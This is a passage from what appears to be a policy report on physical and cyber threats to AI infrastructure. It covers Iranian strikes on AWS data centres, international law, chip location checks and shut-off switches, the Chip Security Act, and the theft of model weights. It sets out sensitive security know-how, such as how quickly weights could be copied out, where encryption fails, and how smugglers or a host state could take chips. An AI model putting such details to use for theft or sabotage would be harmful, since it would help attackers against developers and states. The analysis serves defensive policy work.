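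Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop an AI project, as MAIM's supporters expect rivals to do. But AI runs in buildings much like these, and companies are putting more of them abroad. They contain two very different assets. Compute, meaning the specialised chips and the data centres around them, is heavy and conspicuous. Model weights are a file of the numbers that an AI model learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model.

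### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that the explosions damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that the water used to put out the fires caused more damage. AWS divides each region into at least three separate zones, within 100 kilometres of each other, so that if one fails the others can take over. In the UAE, the drones knocked out two of the three zones. Several large banks, payment companies and the ride and delivery app Careem reported disruptions.

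This kind of backup protects against accidents much better than against an enemy. If each zone independently has a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given year, the chance that at least two of three fail in the same year is about 3 in 10,000. But large data centres are hard to hide, and an enemy who knows where the zones are can disable two on the same night.

AWS told its customers in March to move their work to other regions. Most of those in Bahrain had done so by April, when damage to a second zone made the whole region unavailable. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The region had already been unavailable for about three months, so even a successful strike would have changed little for its customers. In September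 the company said it had exhausted every option for restoring what remained in Bahrain. It also could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the loss as permanent.

The Revolutionary Guard said it hit the Bahrain site because AWS did work there for the American military. AWS would not comment, and there is no public evidence either way. American rules generally keep military data in the United States or on American bases. If any armed forces did use the Gulf sites, they probably used them to run AI close enough to the fighting to keep delays short.

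Iran soon threatened other companies. By 20 March it had named sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and others as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", according to The Intercept (2026). About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets, according to a Modern War Institute article by two US Naval War College researchers.

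Iran attacked data centres, and the United States and Israel may have done so too. The digital-rights group SMEX cites reports that their forces struck at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. Lawfare gives the date as 5 March.

### When a data centre becomes a military target

The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force, while the law of armed conflict governs what it may hit once fighting starts. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Any other building is civilian and illegal to target.

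A data centre is a target only if it is serving the armed forces or is certain to do so later, so Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon do not make every Amazon building a target. A data centre that stores military intelligence or runs military AI would qualify. Having trained a military model last year would not be enough on its own, because destroying the data centre would no longer affect the model.

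An attacker in doubt about whether a building is civilian must presume that it is. Iranian state television said the purpose of the strikes was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. This would be a very poor defence, since Iran needed to know their role before it attacked.

Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count civilian damage when it strikes a data centre that serves both an army and a bank. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a target, and that the attacker need not count damage to the civilian part of it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count that damage, and may not attack if it is excessive compared with the military gain. Backups reduce that gain, because an army that keeps its data in several places loses little when one of them is destroyed. On either view, losing access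 to bank accounts for a week does not count as harm unless people are physically harmed as a result.

Just Security concludes that public information is not enough to judge the Iranian strikes definitively, though they were illegal if the armed forces were neither using the sites nor about to use them. A preventive strike on a data centre training a civilian model would be even harder to justify. The attacker would have to argue that the model was certain to have a military use later, because the law does not accept a purely hypothetical military contribution.

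Governments can reduce the danger to civilians by keeping military computing separate. South Korea's military has its own data centre, so the hackers who reportedly stole its war plans did not disrupt civilian services.

### An enemy, the host and the supplier

In May 2025 Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati plans included a complex in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 gigawatts of power, and OpenAI was eventually to take a fifth of it. By September 2026 OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to unnamed sources in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by MSN. If American companies put their best chips there, three kinds of state could take or disable them.

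An enemy has the simplest means of disabling a data centre, which is to strike it with drones. The drones that Iran used cost tens of thousands of dollars each by most estimates, while a large data centre costs billions. The drones do not have to hit the chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that losing the cooling, the transformers or the generators can shut down a large cluster.

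A state that attacks American compute in the Gulf makes enemies of both the United States and the host country. Iran's strikes put it in an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain as well as the United States. Iran was already under American attack, so it had less to lose by striking than China would in peacetime.

The UAE has responded much as Pakistan did with its warheads. It is considering spreading its planned AI data centres over more sites and putting some of them underground. Putting them underground would protect the chips from drones, but they would still need power lines and cooling equipment, much of which has to be at the surface.

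The host government could take over the site by sending police or passing a law, without a military raid. More quietly, its courts or ministries can order a company to hand over data or change how it operates. Brookings also warns that the host can gradually gain leverage, because a country whose companies have spent billions on a site cannot easily move it during a diplomatic dispute. A host could also secretly let a third country use the chips, which would damage trust only if somebody found out.

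The host would probably lose more than it gained from an open seizure. Large clusters break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A host that seized a cluster would need spare parts, software updates and engineers, and the supplier would stop providing them. The host would also get no newer chips, and other foreign investors would have good reason to leave. These losses matter less to a government that thinks it is about to lose access anyway.

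Taking the chips away would be harder than keeping the site running. Brookings notes that smugglers can carry Nvidia's H100 and H200 AI chips, but that the much larger chips made by Cerebras are harder to steal. A newer Nvidia system puts 72 chips in a rack that weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so 100,000 chips in these racks would weigh about 1,900 tonnes. By comparison, Iran's most enriched uranium fits on one truck.

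The supplier state, usually the United States, can disable compute without physical access to it by forbidding its companies to send parts and software. It can also regulate how foreigners use chips they already have. Under a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026, the operator of a data centre abroad may need a licence if it starts using advanced chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company based in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The United States cannot easily inspect every such data centre, but it can block further chip sales to an operator who breaks the rule.

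A company that runs a cloud service can also close a customer's account. In autumn 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls in a Dutch data centre. Microsoft did this remotely, without needing a special switch in the chips. But customers in other countries learned that an American company could do the same to them, perhaps on the American government's orders.

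The American government has not decided how much compute it wants abroad. On 20 November 2026 Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on companies that build AI data centres in other countries, "because China will take all of them", according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He did not say whether China would seize, buy or rent them, and said he had not yet told his officials about the plan. At the time, his administration was promoting exports of complete American AI systems to allies.

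### Location checks and shut-off switches

A supplier can use a location check to find out roughly where a chip is, and a shut-off switch to stop it from working. Public debate often treats the two as the same thing, partly because a supplier could use a chip's location to decide when to shut it off.

One kind of location check uses a ping, a short message that a trusted computer sends to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

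300,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometres.

If a computer in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, for example, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, so it is not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the secret key. If no reply comes, the chip may be in China or just unplugged.

A shut-off switch could work in two ways. The supplier could send the chip an order to stop, but a holder could block the order by disconnecting the data centre from outside networks. Alternatively, the chip could need a new code from the supplier at regular intervals, such as every month, to keep running. Disconnecting would not help the holder then, but a cut undersea cable or a fault at the supplier could also stop a loyal ally's chips, possibly during a war.

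Somebody who steals the supplier's key could shut down chips all over the world if the chips are designed to stop on the supplier's order, or keep stolen chips running indefinitely if they need the supplier to keep renewing their permission to run.

### The Chip Security Act

The American proposal closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, concerns the location of chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to keep smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. It would allow location checks through facility inspections, company statements or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, by the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year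 to require exported chips to have a mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. The passages Rehman quotes do not require any way to turn the chips off.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections might give a smuggler time to hide evidence before the inspectors arrive. The criticism is fair, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason. Commerce could avoid the problem with surprise inspections or pings.

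In November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, and the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval negotiators needed agreed to include it in the final bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the three bills had changed very little. They are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

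### What Nvidia and China object to

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's leading AI chips, has objected most strongly to shut-off switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them. He argued that a secret way into a chip would help hackers. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. This American encryption device of the 1990s had a built-in way for the government to listen in, and researchers soon found flaws in it.

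The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, has also opposed the location requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. If Foster is right, Nvidia probably objects to location checks more because of concerns about trust and sales than because of engineering problems.

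The Chinese government treats location checks and remote off switches as one threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for sale in China. The regulator cited American calls to track chips and claims that the technology to shut them down remotely already existed. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any such feature.

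China gave no public proof, and it had another reason to complain, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But its suspicion was not absurd. Pakistan had a similar worry about a hidden switch in the American devices for locking warheads. Neither the buyer nor the supplier can easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no secret function.

### ASML's machines in Taiwan

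The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Its biggest customer for them is TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures Nvidia's AI chips. In May 2024, in the best-known report of a working shut-off, Bloomberg wrote that the two companies had ways to disable these machines if China invaded Taiwan. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that American officials had raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could shut the machines off remotely.

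The report came from anonymous sources, so outsiders do not know how the shut-off would work or whether anyone has fully tested it. The shut-off may add little to the obstacles an invader would face anyway, because the machines need regular service and spare parts from ASML. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad.

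Disabling the lithography machines would stop the production of new chips but would not affect chips that TSMC had already made and sold, including those in Taiwanese data centres. The researchers writing for the Modern War Institute note that Taiwan is building AI data centres in the south of the island, far from the capital, where analysts expect an invasion to concentrate. They think seizing those sites intact could become an important task for Chinese forces. Disabling the machines would not remove this reason for an attack.

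### Does a known switch deter seizure?

A switch can deter a seizure only if the state considering it knows about the switch. Suppose a working cluster is worth 100 to that state, a disabled one is worth 10, and seizing it costs 40. If the switch works with probability q, the seizure is worth

100(1 − q) + 10q = 100 − 90q.

This is less than the cost if q is above about 67 percent, so the switch deters even if it is fairly unreliable. But suppose the attacker mainly wants to deprive its rival of the chips, and so values the disabled cluster at 50. The seizure is worth at least 50 whether or not the switch works, so the attacker goes ahead. The switch might even help the attacker by disabling the chips.

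Suppose a buyer values American chips at 20 more than the next best ones and would lose 200 if the supplier shut them off. It will buy elsewhere if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the supplier will use the switch on it. The supplier wants thieves to believe that the switch will work and customers to believe that it won't be used on them. Both can be true, but customers have only the supplier's promise not to use it, which is a commercial version of Fearon's commitment problem.

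There is some evidence that such fears drive buyers away. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as exempt from the rules. A former congressman who voted for the change recounts this history in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and predicts the new chip bills will have the same effect. He notes the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

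The satellite case is relevant, though the buyers were avoiding paperwork and delay rather than an off switch. The Huawei figure is weaker evidence, because American export limits and the Chinese government's wish for domestic chips pushed Chinese buyers towards Huawei, and would have done so even if nobody had proposed tracking chips.

ASML's experience suggests that buyers may tolerate a remote off switch when they have no alternative. TSMC has kept buying ASML's machines since the report of the switch came out, because nobody else sells them. It also shares ASML's interest in stopping an invader. A Gulf state that buys AI chips, by contrast, may one day have a dispute with the United States itself, and it could turn to Huawei if Chinese chips were good enough and available.

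A supplier could reassure buyers by requiring the host government's agreement before the chips' off switch could be used. The switch would still deter a foreign invader, unless the invader captured the officials whose agreement was needed, but it would be useless against a host government that seized the chips itself. A location check probably worries buyers less than a switch and helps against smuggling, but it would do little to deter an army that has taken a data centre and doesn't care whether others know.

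### Copying weights and taking them away

A spy who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the holder can still run the model. The holder loses exclusive possession, which may be worth a great deal, but may not notice the copying. The operation can therefore stay clandestine indefinitely, unlike a seizure of uranium or chips.

The files are also small, even though they cost a lot to make. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) takes up about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each number takes one byte. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could move the file in a little over 13 minutes. It would also fit on a drive the size of a thumb.

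The thief still needs compute to run the model. One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, could just about hold a model of this size. It could serve only a small number of users, and a state that wanted the model to do the work of thousands of researchers would need a large data centre. Disabling a thief's compute would therefore limit how much it could do with a stolen model, but probably couldn't stop it from running the model on a small scale.

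Copying a rival's model weights can help a state end the rival's monopoly, which is why the CNAS study recommends preparing to steal Chinese technology if China builds AGI first. Copying doesn't help a state that thinks the model itself is dangerous, because that state would want to destroy every copy. An attack on one data centre would leave the backups intact, so the state would have to know where all the copies were, including any that an employee or another spy had made.

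Even a country that wanted to give up a model could not easily prove that it had done so. IAEA inspectors can compare the uranium a country has produced with what it has used, shipped out and still has. If the amounts match, little can be missing. This method would not work for model weights because, unlike uranium, they can be copied. A country could erase a thousand disks in front of inspectors and still have another copy elsewhere.

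Model weights are hard to get back once they leak. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA on the internet, within about a week of Meta giving them to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people had already downloaded them and kept sharing them. Meta later published the weights of its next models itself.

Encryption can partly protect model weights held abroad. A developer can keep the weights at a foreign site only in encrypted form and release the key only to chips that pass a security check. If a hostile party takes over the site, the developer can withhold the key, leaving the encrypted file useless. However, chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so this fails if an intruder can copy them at that point. Encryption would also protect mainly against outsiders, since the developer still has the key.

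### How well developers protect weights

The fullest public study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND. They listed 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. They concluded that no developer could yet reach the highest level, and that doing so would probably require government help.

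In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic said it had strengthened its security for a new model with more than 100 measures. They were meant to stop skilled criminals and other non-state attackers, and the company did not claim that they would stop the most determined states. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. With a hypothetical limit of 10 megabits a second, copying out a terabyte would take more than nine days, compared with about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, giving defenders much more time to notice.

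Developers publish such claims about themselves, and outsiders can rarely test them. In the best-known cases, people who had permission to have the weights leaked them, as happened with LLaMA and, in January 2024, with a model by the French company Mistral. These leaks show that trusted insiders can defeat strong security, much as Clary feared in Pakistan, but they do not show how often spies have succeeded. In August 2026 Brookings still listed the theft of weights from sites abroad among the risks that its researchers had yet to rank by likelihood and severity.

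When a developer keeps model weights abroad, local staff, local contractors and the host government might also gain access to them. The developer can limit the damage from a theft by keeping its most advanced models at home and running only older or smaller ones abroad. It would lose some of the benefit of the foreign site, but raiders or a dishonest technician could then take only the less advanced models.

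### Uranium, chips and weights compared

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Enough for several bombs fits on a truck | A large cluster fills whole buildings | A large model fits on a small drive |
| How a rival finds them | Inspections, spies and satellites, if the material stays put | Satellites and the need for power and cooling | Almost entirely through spies and hackers |
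| What a theft does to the holder | It loses the material | It loses the computing power | It keeps its own copy |
| Remote shut-off | Impossible | Possible if the supplier builds it in | Possible only for encrypted copies |
| How the holder recovers | Months or years of enrichment | It buys more chips, if someone will sell them | It uses a backup |
| Checking that it is all gone | Possible with good records and access | Possible if inspectors can count the chips | No reliable method |
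| How long it stays useful | Indefinitely | A few years | Until better models appear |

Compute is easier to find and disable than weights because a large cluster needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, whereas weights stored on a disk need neither. A rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. Another state can disable a cluster by cutting off its power, bombing its transformers or withholding spare parts.

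AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium because they are scarce machines that a few suppliers can withhold, and breaking them slows future production. Bombing Iran's enrichment plants did not remove the uranium they had already enriched, and destroying a cluster would not remove the weights it had already trained. But Iran's stockpile has a fixed size, and inspectors could measure it if Iran let them in. A state can keep copying weights after an attack, so disabling compute works best before a training run produces the model the attacker fears.
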